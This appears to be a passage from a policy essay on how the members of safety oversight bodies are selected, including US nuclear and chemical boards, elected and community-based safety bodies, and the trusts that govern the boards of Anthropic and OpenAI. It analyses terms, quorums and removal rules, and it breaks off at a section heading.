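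The only consequence of delay is that the president must send reports, so a president could leave a seat empty for a full five-year term by sending about 19 of them. The rule is still worth copying because it puts a reason on record and gives a committee a regular opportunity to object. It would work better if the deadline were counted from a date before the term ended rather than from the day it ended.

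### Confirmation and its delays

Confirmation lets a second institution reject an unqualified or conflicted nominee. Its main drawback is delay. The Senate took about eight months to confirm Johnson and Owens for the CSB in 2021. If a president uses the full 180 days to choose a nominee for the DNFSB and the Senate then takes eight months, the seat will be empty for about 14 months of a 60-month term without anyone missing a deadline. If the president had to nominate someone 180 days before the term ended, the gap would be about two months.

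Late nominations are common enough to affect boards in good standing too. On 10 November 2026, President Trump nominated Peter Feldman for another term on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which polices dangerous household goods. The term had begun two weeks earlier, on 27 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026). The law firm thought the administration might want a vote before the end of the year because the membership of Congress would change in January.

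A legislature can shorten the confirmation process without giving up its vote. It could promise a committee hearing within 60 days and a vote within 120, or allow a nominee to serve temporarily if no vote takes place by then. Temporary service is riskier because it rewards a president for sending a nominee whom the legislature dislikes, and because a member awaiting confirmation has a reason to avoid upsetting anyone who will vote on it.

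### Setting and staggering terms

Staggered terms limit how much of a board one president can choose, but five-year terms on a five-member board don't limit it much. If one term ends every 30 June and a president takes office in January 2029, four terms end before the president leaves in January 2033. The third ends in June 2031, about two and a half years in, and a president who fills all three seats will have chosen a majority of the board.

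Slow confirmation changes the result. The table assumes that the president nominates a successor when each term ends, that no member leaves early, and that the Senate takes eight months to confirm each nominee.

| Term ends | Seats open to the president so far | Successor arrives |
|---|---|---|
| June 2029 | 1 | February 2030 |
| June 2030 | 2 | February 2031 |
| June 2031 | 3 | February 2032 |
| June 2032 | 4 | February 2033, after the president has left |

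The president now gains a majority with less than a year left in the term, and the next president probably fills the fourth seat. But one resignation or dismissal can bring the majority forward to the second June, so a president who wants control quickly has a reason to encourage members to leave.

A legislature could stop a one-term president from choosing a majority of a five-member board by giving members ten-year terms, with one ending every two years. The president would then fill two seats in four years if nobody left early. Nine-year terms on a nine-member board, with one ending each year, would similarly limit the president to four of the nine seats. But long terms also keep poor appointees in office longer, and members' technical knowledge can become outdated. Someone appointed to an AI safety board in 2020 for ten years would now be judging systems that mostly did not exist when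 they were chosen. Boards with long terms therefore need a workable procedure for removing members who stop doing the job.

A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the appointing authority. To limit this, the DNFSB's law has an unusual rule that the president may reappoint a member only if the Senate confirmed that member more than two years into the first term. Nobody may have a third term. A member who arrives on time therefore serves up to five years and cannot seek another term, while one who arrives 30 months late serves the remaining 30 months and may then serve five more years.

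DNFSB terms, like NRC terms, start and end on fixed dates, so a member who takes office late serves a shorter term. This makes some vacancies hard to fill. If a member resigns with 14 months left and the search and confirmation take ten, the successor serves only four months, and few people would leave a good job for that. A president can make the offer more attractive by nominating the same person for both the remainder and the next full term.

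At the CSB, by contrast, a new member gets a full five-year term whenever they join. This makes recruitment easier and leaves seats empty for less of the time. With an 18-month delay in filling each vacancy, a seat is occupied 77% of the time, compared with 70% on a board with calendar-based terms. But once the members' end dates have bunched together, as the CSB's have, nothing spreads them out again.

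### How often a board loses its quorum

Vacancies do most harm when they leave too few members to act. Suppose each of a board's five seats is filled 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the quorum is three. Under the binomial distribution, the board has no members 0.2% of the time, one member 2.8% of the time and two members 13.2% of the time. It therefore lacks a quorum about 16% of the time, or nearly ten months in every five years. Another 31% of the time it has exactly three members, so one illness or recusal can stop it from acting.

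Small improvements in filling seats make a large difference:

| Average vacancy in each five-year term | Share of time each seat has a member | Share of time without a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90% | 0.9% |
| 12 months | 80% | 5.8% |
| 18 months | 70% | 16.3% |
| 24 months | 60% | 31.7% |

The assumption that vacancies are independent is doubtful, because the same president and Senate fill every seat. Suppose the two cooperate half the time, and each seat is filled 90% of the time when they cooperate and 50% of the time when they do not. Each seat is still filled 70% of the time on average, but the board now lacks a quorum 25% of the time.

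Staggered terms limit a president's influence and also keep a slow appointment process from shutting the board down. If the five terms end a year apart and every seat then stays empty for 18 months, the board never has more than two vacancies and never loses its quorum. If all five terms end together, the same delay leaves the board with no members for 18 months in every 60, or 30% of the time, although each seat is empty for the same share of time as under staggered terms.

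Without one, the CSB has had only one or two members for much of the time since 2020. Both current members' terms end in early 2027. If confirmation took eight months, as it did for Johnson and Owens, the president would have had to nominate successors by about mid-2026 to avoid a gap.

The NRC's staggered terms could not prevent unscheduled departures. In 2025, the year President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the commission fell to three members, the minimum for a quorum. The Senate's confirmation of Douglas Weaver that December brought it back to five, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC updates* (2026). It still had five members in early August 2026, when the NRC (2026) recorded a 5–0 vote.

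Losing a quorum can stop most of an agency's work. According to Crowell & Moring, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could not make rules, vote on enforcement or issue guidance, among other things, without one. It regained its quorum in 2026, when the Senate confirmed two commissioners to join Feldman, who had been acting chairman since January 2025.

Legislatures can plan for a board losing its quorum. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) may hold hearings without one. If vacancies or incapacity leave the board without a quorum, the chair has 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees. The chair may then carry out the board's functions for up to a year in consultation with another member. To make a recommendation to the Secretary of Energy or open an investigation, the chair must wait 30 days after telling the committees, get another member's agreement and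 notify the committees again within 30 days of acting. A chair who is the only remaining member cannot use this exception, because there is nobody to consult.

The CSB's fallback is more generous. It lowers the quorum to however many members are in office, with no time limit. That seems reasonable for a board that only investigates and recommends, but it would be dangerous at a regulator, where one person could license a reactor. The DNFSB's version is a better model for boards with more power, partly because its one-year limit gives the appointing authority more reason to fill the seats.

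Holdovers create a similar problem. If any member may stay until a successor arrives, the board always looks full, but the president can end a holdover's service at any time by getting a successor confirmed. A holdover may therefore hesitate to criticise the administration. The DNFSB limits how many members are in that position by allowing holdovers only when they are needed for a quorum. If there are two holdovers and a new member's arrival means only one is still needed, the one whose term expired first must leave.

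### The 2026 rule on the reactor safeguards committee

The NRC appoints members of its reactor safeguards committee without a Senate vote, which avoids confirmation delays. The NRC also has great influence over the committee's work. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. NRC minutes show that the committee began working under the order that June.

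The NRC put the change into its regulations with a rule published in the Federal Register on 17 November 2026. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the rule sets a minimum of seven members, whereas the law had set only a maximum of 15. The committee had operated with nine members over the previous year, so the NRC expected no measurable savings from the new minimum.

A minimum size stops future commissioners from shrinking the committee to two or three people, but they could treat the minimum as a target. If each member works about 100 days a year, nine members can supply about 900 days of work and seven about 700. A seven-member committee might have one specialist each in reactor physics, cooling, materials, earthquakes, control systems, human factors and risk analysis. A single retirement would then leave it without anyone in that field, and finding a replacement would be slow because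 collecting résumés alone takes three months.

The rule makes larger changes to the committee's work. The NRC will no longer have to send the committee applications to renew reactor licences. The committee loses its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research. It also loses the power to recommend that the NRC start writing a rule and to get an answer within 90 days. Its reviews will focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and exclude matters such as off-site emergency planning and physical security. The commissioners can still ask it for a particular review or study.

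Supporters say the committee was repeating work the NRC's staff had already done. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, called the renewal reviews a bottleneck and counted 85 upcoming renewals that would now avoid them. Before the executive order, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) had urged the commissioners to direct the committee towards novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also backed the rule, describing it as "reflective of our mission" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

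Most of the saved labour comes from ending the research reviews, which no licence applicant was waiting for. According to Gayed, the NRC estimated that each renewal would need 87.5 fewer hours of review, or about 7,400 hours over 85 renewals. Ending the research reviews would save 73,100 hours, nearly ten times as many. The committee may still have delayed renewals, since a few hours of review can mean months of waiting for a meeting.

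That review also let the committee tell the NRC that it was studying the wrong things. An adviser who answers only the questions it is given is unlikely to raise others. For example, radiation slowly weakens a reactor's pressure vessel. This is well known and so may not count as novel, but it could be the most important issue in deciding whether to run an old plant for another 20 years. The commissioners could still refer such a case if they or their staff recognised the problem.

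The NRC issued the rule as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes that an agency considers uncontroversial. It would take effect automatically on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC received significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. By the start of December, no such comments had stopped it. Significant objections might only delay the rule, because the NRC published a matching proposed rule at the same time and would treat them as comments on that proposal.

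Objections can also stop one part of a rule while the rest goes ahead. In an earlier direct final rule, the NRC put expiry dates on several of its regulations. It received significant adverse comments about the regulation on aircraft impacts, but confirmed that the rest of the rule would take effect on 8 January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026).

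Congress may go further. The House passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and the bill went to the Senate. Under the new rule, the committee must still review the applications that the Atomic Energy Act lists, such as those to build certain reactors. The bill would end that requirement too and let the NRC decide which applications the committee sees, according to *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office. The commissioners would then choose the members, decide whether to reappoint them and pick the applications they review. If Congress gives the NRC that choice, it could also let a set number of committee members, perhaps three, demand a review the commissioners had not requested.

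## Choosing members by election or from affected communities

All the boards in the previous section depend on a government for their members, and a government may want a board that raises fewer concerns than people near the hazard would like. Members of some safety bodies are instead chosen by voters, the workforce, or the towns and organisations that an accident would harm. These groups often have more to lose than government officials, but they also tend to have less technical knowledge and less money than the industry. Both problems recur in the cases below.

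### Statewide elections in Texas

Texas elects the three members of its Railroad Commission in statewide partisan elections for six-year terms, normally filling one seat every two years. The commission oversees drilling, pipelines, natural gas facilities, well plugging and oilfield waste, according to FOX 4's *LIVE RESULTS* (2026). It can grant or refuse permits and fine operators, so it has far more power than most of the bodies in this section.

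In May 2026, Bo French, a former county party chairman, beat the sitting commissioner, Jim Wright, by 1.2 percentage points in a Republican primary runoff. French campaigned less on the commission's technical work than on his support for President Trump, according to CBS News' *Texas Republicans pick controversial outsider Bo French over incumbent in primary*. In November, French lost to Jon Rosenthal, a Democratic state representative who had worked as an oil industry engineer for 25 years. Rosenthal led by 52.5% to 45.6% with about 93% of the votes counted, according to CBS News' *Democrat Jon Rosenthal defeats Republican Bo French in ugly race*. He is the first Democrat to win a seat on the commission since 1990, and Republicans still hold the other two, according to Texas Public Radio's *Democrat Jon Rosenthal defeats Bo French in historic Texas Railroad Commission race* (2026).

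Texas voters chose an engineer, but perhaps not because he was one. CBS News thought French's comments about immigrants, Muslims and Jews had mainly decided the race. Even with a separate election for regulators, the race focused on national politics rather than regulation.

The stage of an election that usually matters most draws the fewest voters. No Democrat had won statewide office in Texas for decades, so the Republican runoff looked likely to decide who would regulate the industry. Andrew Cates, a campaign finance lawyer, told The Texas Tribune that turnout "drops dramatically" in a runoff, which makes each vote more expensive to win.

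Much of the commissioners' campaign money comes from the companies they regulate. Sierra Club's *Running On Hydrocarbons* (2017) reported that three commissioners raised more than $11 million between 2010 and June 2016, 60% of it from the oil and gas industry. The state's top three politicians got between 14% and 21% of their money from the industry in 2013–2016. Texas sets no limit on contributions to these campaigns, according to DeSmog's *Texas Oil Regulators Profit from the Companies They Oversee* (2021). Incumbents can far outraise their opponents. Before the 2024 election, Commissioner Christi Craddick had raised more than $10 million since 2019, while her three opponents together had raised less than $30,000, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Millions Pour in to Reelect Texas Oil and Gas Regulator*.

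It is harder to show that donations change decisions. The Texas Tribune's *Company that wants to build oilfield dump in East Texas gave $53,750* (2023) reported that the company gave the money to the state's regulators while it was seeking a permit for the dump. Craddick denied that campaign contributions had any effect. Better-funded candidates also lose. In the 2020 primary, Wright beat an incumbent who had raised significantly more, even though the commission had fined a business Wright once owned for leaking tanks and waste piled on bare ground. He paid $181,519, according to The Texas Tribune's *Republican Jim Wright ahead of Chrysta Castañeda in Texas Railroad Commission race* (2020). In 2026 the main oil and gas trade association gave Wright about $100,000, but he lost the runoff to French. French's largest backers were oil magnates who spent about $1 million, so both candidates had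 oil money behind them.

In 2010 the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews Texas state agencies, recommended that the governor appoint the commissioners instead (Stiles, 2010). Appointment would probably reduce the industry's influence without ending it, because governors also need campaign money. A smaller reform would require commissioners to step aside from cases involving their donors, but a company could then disqualify all three members of a three-member commission by donating to each of them. A cap on donations from companies with pending cases avoids that problem.

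A law could also require candidates to have some experience in engineering, geology or safety regulation. The wording would matter, because a requirement for "industry experience" would have admitted Wright on the basis of the waste business.

### The Sacramento vote on Rancho Seco

Voters in Sacramento elected the board of the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned power company, and then made its biggest safety decision themselves. SMUD owned the Rancho Seco nuclear plant, about 25 miles from the city centre. According to Sabey, each of five wards of equal population elected one director for a four-year term. The directors set policy for the whole utility, so they were responsible for both the plant's safety and its costs. The NRC regulated the plant from outside.

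In June 1988, Sacramento voters kept the Rancho Seco nuclear plant open for another year by a margin of about 2,000 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rancho Seco A-Plant Facing a Live-or-Die Decision From Voters*. A year later, 53.4% voted against keeping it open. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant* reports that about 40% of registered voters took part. The district had roughly 530,000 voters, so about 113,000 people, or 21% of the electorate, voted to close a working reactor.

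The vote was not binding, though most of the directors had promised to follow it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that on election night the board's president said he would still consider selling the plant to someone who would run it, and that opponents were ready to sue. That October, SMUD reported to the NRC in its *Operating Plant Status Report* (1989) that the reactor was still in cold shutdown following the vote.

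The Rancho Seco referendum is a poor guide to how voters judge danger. The plant's opponents argued mostly about cost, and they won despite a $580,000 industry campaign. The plant had produced only 44% of its capacity during its trial year, and customers could see that record without understanding reactor safety. Voters might have strongly supported a reliable plant with a dangerous hidden fault. *Ranch Seco* (1989), in *Energy Economist*, noted that fifteen earlier referendums had gone the other way. The households nearest the plant also had only a small share of the votes.

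The elected directors often quarrelled in public, particularly over repairs to the plant, and SMUD's employees resented them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The nuclear industry's own watchdog noted the rift. Directors who aren't engineers rely on the staff to tell them what needs repair, and a hostile staff may tell them less. An elected board could at least get a second opinion by hiring an engineer who reports to the directors rather than to the plant manager.

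### Elections by offshore workers

Workers on an oil platform know things the public cannot, such as which alarms people ignore. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. In June 1989, after consulting employers and unions, the British government laid regulations before Parliament that let offshore workers elect safety representatives (Hansard, 1989). The regulations came into force that September.

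Under *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989*, the platform's manager divides the workforce into constituencies based on factors such as where people work, what they do and who employs them. The manager must consult the platform's safety committee if it has one. A candidate for safety representative must belong to the constituency and needs one fellow member to nominate them and another to second the nomination. The workers then vote by secret ballot, a step covered in *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations* from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

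Each constituency has at most 40 people and at least one representative, according to Step Change in Safety's *The SI971 Elected Safety Representative*. A platform with 160 workers would therefore have at least four representatives. They get paid time off for their duties and for training. They can also contact the HSE, which has legal power over the platform, directly if the manager ignores a problem they raise.

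Small constituencies avoid many of the problems seen in Texas. A candidate can reach 39 colleagues without a television campaign, and those colleagues have seen the candidate at work. They can also see before the next election whether their representative got a broken valve fixed. In Maskin and Tirole's model, elections are preferable when voters learn the results that quickly.

The weak point is that the manager, whom the representatives may have to criticise, draws the constituencies and decides whether each candidate is eligible. A manager could weaken the vote of a small group of outspoken maintenance workers by putting them in a large constituency of caterers and drillers. Consultation with the safety committee makes this harder, but a regulator could prevent it by approving the boundaries itself. Many offshore workers also work for contractors and may worry that their firm will lose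 its next contract if they complain.

The available evaluation covers compliance rather than accidents. *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (Safety and Health Practitioner, 2011) reports that HSE inspectors made 41 inspections of 25 operators and other responsible companies over about six months and found that most followed the rules. But a company can hold proper elections and still ignore the elected representatives. Comparing accidents before and after 1989 would not show whether the representatives improved safety, because Britain rewrote much of its offshore safety law in the years after Piper Alpha. A better study might compare platforms by how many of their representatives' complaints led to repairs.

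### Seats for the communities around Prince William Sound

The main victims of the Exxon Valdez oil spill were fishermen, towns and Alaska Native communities along hundreds of miles of coast, not the ship's workers. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) has 20 directors for its 19 member organisations, according to its *Science Night 2024* (2024). Its membership list includes cities such as Cordova and Valdez, the Native villages of Chenega and Tatitlek, a fishermen's association, an environmental coalition and the state chamber of commerce. The council monitors environmental damage. It also advises on permits, regulations and tanker operations and reviews plans for preventing and cleaning up spills, but it cannot veto any of them.

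The council's bylaws require the board to confirm each organisation's choice of representative. Terms expire at an annual meeting, but organisations can keep the same person for a long time. In March 2026, the council wrote to the mayor of Whittier because the term of Mike Bender, the city's representative since 2015, was about to end (PWSRCAC, 2026). The letter described the qualities the city should look for, which is an easy way to improve the choice while leaving it to the community.

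A seat that belongs to a group can become vacant if the group loses interest. The Alaska Wilderness, Recreation & Tourism Association gave up its seat in January 2015, according to PWSRCAC's *Creation and Appointment of Temporary Recreation Seat* (2023). The council eventually created a temporary recreation seat and looked for an organisation to take it over. A newly formed coalition took the seat and chose Jim Herbert, who had held the temporary seat for the previous year and chaired one of the council's committees (PWSRCAC's *New member entity joins Council*). Recreational users now have a permanent seat, but the coalition's stated mission is to assist the council, so it may be less of an outside check than a club with its own members and interests would be.

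The council is funded by the company it monitors, Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the terminal. Alyeska was paying $3.7 million a year under a long-term contract, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. To keep the arrangement, the council must show the Coast Guard every year that it broadly represents the local communities and serves the goals of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A long contract protects the council better than an annual grant would, because Alyeska cannot simply cut the payment after a critical report. The council could still become cautious as the contract nears renewal.

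The money also makes lay members useful. A fisherman may know where currents will carry oil but not whether a tug has enough power to hold a tanker in a storm. PWSRCAC's *Long Range Planning* lists $80,000 in the 2025 financial year for reviewing spill plans, and proposes treating the review as a protected project that doesn't compete with others for money. The directors can therefore get technical work done without relying on Alyeska's engineers.

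### Three appointing authorities at Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee reviews the safety of California's last operating nuclear power plant, which belongs to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Two elected officials, the governor and the attorney general, and the appointed chair of the California Energy Commission each choose one of its three members. Their three-year terms are staggered, so one seat comes up each year. The committee visits the plant, holds public meetings and publishes findings and recommendations, but it cannot order PG&E to do anything.

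The appointing authorities must choose from a list. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) advertises each vacancy and asks the public to comment on the applicants (CPUC *Resolution E-5460*, 2026). Its president then forwards up to three new candidates, plus the current member if they want to continue. All must have experience in nuclear power and safety. For the term that began on 1 July 2026, the CPUC advertised on 9 January and approved the list on 11 June, which left the governor less than three weeks to choose.

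The committee's three appointing authorities are less separate than they look, which weakens the protection they should give against control by one politician. California's governor also selects the chair of the Energy Commission and the president of the CPUC. Only the attorney general is elected independently of the governor, and even the attorney general has to choose from the CPUC president's list. To get three separate choices, the state could let a university or an engineering society draw up the list for one of the seats.

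The list can also be very short, as in 2026, when it had two names. Per Peterson, a Berkeley professor of nuclear engineering, joined the committee in 2004 and was finishing his seventh term. Michael Quinn, a consultant with more than 45 years in the industry, had also been on the list in 2024 and 2025. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, two local groups that have long criticised the plant, supported Quinn. The committee has no seat for lay members, so public comment was the groups' main way to influence the choice.

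The committee's conflict rules limit income and gifts from PG&E and investments in it. They also bar anyone who has supported or opposed PG&E as a witness or formal participant in licensing or CPUC proceedings about the plant. This excludes both the company's hired experts and the local critics who know the plant best. The rules are looser about ties to the rest of the industry. Peterson works part-time as chief nuclear officer of Kairos Power, a company developing a new type of reactor, and the CPUC found that he had no conflict because he had received nothing from PG&E. That is reasonable for most questions about Diablo Canyon's equipment, but less reassuring if a finding could affect public support for nuclear power in general.

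The committee pays its members well enough for them to prepare properly. They receive $10,800 a year, $270 an hour for meetings, and the same rate for other committee work beyond the first 40 hours. A member who spent 50 hours in meetings and 100 hours on other work would earn $40,500. Electricity customers pay most of the cost through a charge on their bills, so the committee does not have to negotiate its budget with PG&E.

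### Community members of biosafety committees

US laboratories that work with engineered organisms often have lay members on their safety committees because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, requires them. The NIH requires institutions to have an institutional biosafety committee review their experiments. The current NIH Guidelines, dated April 2024 and quoted in the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*, require each committee to have at least five members. At least two must have no other affiliation with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

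NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published that August, proposes to replace the Guidelines with a policy that covers a wider range of biohazards. The draft keeps the two unaffiliated members and explicitly requires that they have votes. Comments closed on 19 October. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, and the Guidelines apply until then.

Both sets of rules set the minimum at two seats, however large the committee is. Two lay members make up 40% of a committee of five but can easily become a token presence on a larger one. At a meeting of NIH's own committee in April 2026, two of the ten members present were unaffiliated (NIH, 2026). The quorum was five, so the other eight could have met without them. The Guidelines do not define a quorum, and NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* only recommends that at least one unaffiliated member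 attend each meeting. Institutions could require this for a quorum with little disruption, because if each of the two attends 80% of meetings, independently of the other, both will be absent from only 4%.

The institution also chooses the community members of its biosafety committee, and the draft's membership rules set no term for them. Those rules do not exclude scientists, so a virologist from a nearby university could take a community seat. She might spot a bad protocol faster than any other member, but she might also share her colleagues' view of which risks are normal. NIH has stricter rules for committees that review animal research, where the unaffiliated member may not be a current or former user of laboratory animals, or a close relative of anyone at the institution. Local government could go further by nominating the biosafety committee's community members.

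Some evidence from animal research suggests that committee members lean towards the institution. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a Canadian study in which interviews with 28 committee members at four universities showed a bias towards institutional or scientific interests. The study was small, and biosafety committees may behave differently because a leak could infect the scientists themselves.

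Practical help can enable lay members to take part in meetings rather than just observe. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Guidance for IBC Community Representatives* (2023), written for a Massachusetts city with many biotechnology laboratories, advises committees to review questions from the previous meeting and keep the agenda on biological risk and safety. It also suggests asking the community member whether the level of detail is right. NIH's draft would make institutions responsible for training members and require them to post minutes online for at least five years, so neighbours could check whether their representatives had asked questions. None of these measures gives lay members independent technical advice, but a city with many laboratories could pay one biosafety specialist to advise the community members of all its committees.

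### Drawing citizens by lot in Germany

Random selection avoids both the influence of campaign money and the hand-picking of local residents. Germany uses it for part of the National Citizens' Oversight Committee, which monitors the search for a burial site for high-level nuclear waste. Parliament's two chambers appoint 12 of the committee's 18 members, all public figures. The environment minister formally appoints the other six, who are citizens chosen through a process that begins with a lottery.

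nexus Institut's *Selection of citizens as members in the National Citizens Oversight Committee* describes the process in one round. A random draw from across the country produced a forum of 170 people, who chose 40 of their number as electors. The electors then chose three committee members. The citizens serve for three years and can stand again, and three of the six seats come up every 18 months, according to BMU's *Abschlussbericht Bürgerauswahl NBG*, a German government report. One of the three seats is for a representative of the younger generation.

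A lottery may pick someone with no interest in the work. The two rounds of voting deal with this by letting the forum's members choose people who have impressed them in discussion. But the process is laborious and only partly random. In one round, interviewers called 53,048 random telephone numbers to find participants, and people who agree to spend days discussing nuclear waste are unlikely to be typical of those who answer the phone.

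Citizens on the committee have good access to information. According to the National Citizens' Oversight Committee, members can question the responsible agencies at any time, see all the agencies' files on the site search and make recommendations to parliament. The committee does not judge whether a particular site is safe, so its citizens need less technical knowledge than members of a reactor safety board. They also sit beside twelve public figures, some of them scientists. The citizens can ask these members for explanations but may find it hard to contradict them.

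The village of Gorleben has long been at the centre of the German dispute over nuclear waste. Clean Energy Wire's *The nuclear conflict* reported that anti-nuclear activists there objected to random selection in the site search, saying it was meant to keep outspoken opponents out of the decision. Whatever the intention, a national lottery gives someone who has spent thirty years studying the local salt dome almost no chance of a seat. If a government wants that knowledge on a board, it could reserve a seat or two for organisations near the possible sites and fill the others by lot.

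## Choosing the people who control the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body power over the company's board of directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's is a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. Each body chooses its own new members, with no government, electorate or local community selecting them, so it matters a great deal who the first members were and who can remove later ones. Even well-chosen members may struggle to use their powers when founders, staff and investors oppose them, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023.

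### How Anthropic's trust works

In an ordinary company, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this arrangement works badly for AI, because a dangerous model could harm people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against stockholders' profits, but the public cannot replace directors who ignore those interests.

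Anthropic tried to fill this gap by creating a trust that holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they don't lose money if a director they chose votes to delay a profitable model.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now fill vacancies themselves. They must first consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped the company design the arrangement. Consultation gives the directors less power than a veto would, but it makes the system partly circular, since the trustees choose most of the directors and the directors advise on who becomes a trustee.

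At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the company promised it a majority by 2027. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports that by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust controlled four. Common stockholders had elected two of the other three directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected the third, Yasmin Razavi.

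Directors chosen by the trust lost their majority on Anthropic's board in May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's four seats. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. loops reported that the company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would therefore have decided whether to release a model if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay it and the other three had wanted to release it.

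The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly excessive cost. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees cannot veto the transfer, but they could replace their directors before it went ahead, provided the warning came early enough for them to find new ones.

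### The trustees since 2023

Two of the first five trustees had a strong background in AI safety. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, and Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research institute. The other three led charities. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, came from the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl from Evidence Action and Zach Robinson from Effective Ventures US.

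Both safety experts soon left. Matheny stepped down over a possible conflict of interest, and Christiano left before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The trust had not filled either seat by 31 May, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the same forum. The next trustee, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025, so three people ran the trust for more than a year. If the trust decides by simple majority, two of them could have chosen a director.

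Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined in January 2026. By July, Anthropic had announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Shah was still chair in October, according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

These later appointments added knowledge of national security, law and economics, but did little to replace the expertise the trust lost when Christiano left. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's 2023 account partly answers this criticism. Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions about AI, and trustees need less technical knowledge to recognise a good director than to judge a model.

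That answer depends on the directors having the knowledge the trustees lack. In October 2026 the trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. None of them had made a career in AI safety research, but Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies must test dangerous products before selling them. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust could use its fourth seat for someone who has personally tested AI models for dangerous behaviour.

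Letting trustees choose their successors protects the trust from investors who want it to be more compliant, but over time it may also fill the trust with people who know and agree with one another. Morley and colleagues compared the method to how non-profit hospital directors choose new directors. The method is familiar, but a hospital also has licensing inspectors and patients who can sue it. Anthropic could get some of the same outside scrutiny by letting an independent body, such as a national academy of sciences, choose one or two of the five trustees.

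### How a trustee can lose their seat

Morley and colleagues explained that one-year terms ensure that trustees are often re-evaluated by their peers. A trustee who stops reading the papers can soon be replaced. But the same rule lets a majority drop a colleague for an inconvenient opinion, without showing any neglect of duty. If a simple majority decides, three of the five trustees could replace the other two with allies within a year.

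The 2023 accounts by Anthropic and its lawyers describe no vote to remove a trustee mid-term. According to those accounts, however, the company can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Courts can generally remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, so a trustee who took bribes could probably be removed this way, but one who merely chose weak directors would be much harder to remove.

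The other way is to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders can do this by agreement. At first the trustees and the directors could too, but this option was to end once the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. In principle, such an amendment could shorten a trustee's term, change how trustees are chosen or take away their power over directors.

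*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders dislike. Whether it could depends heavily on the size of the stockholder supermajority needed to override it. At 60%, a few large investors might be able to assemble that supermajority in a week, while at 95%, many individual holders could each block it. Anthropic did not give the figures in its 2023 account.

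Anthropic defends the override on the grounds that the trust is an experiment, which the company may have got wrong. Five trustees whom no one else can remove could wreck a company through bad judgement or personal feuds. The lawyers also saw the override as a protection for stockholders. These are good reasons to have an override, but they don't justify keeping its terms secret.

loops examined Anthropic's charter in early October 2026 and found some reassurance in it, because stockholders could not use it to convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares unless the trust agreed. Any way to bypass the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. loops urged Anthropic to publish that agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint, and thought the company might do so during its share offering.

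### The founders' vote and the share offering

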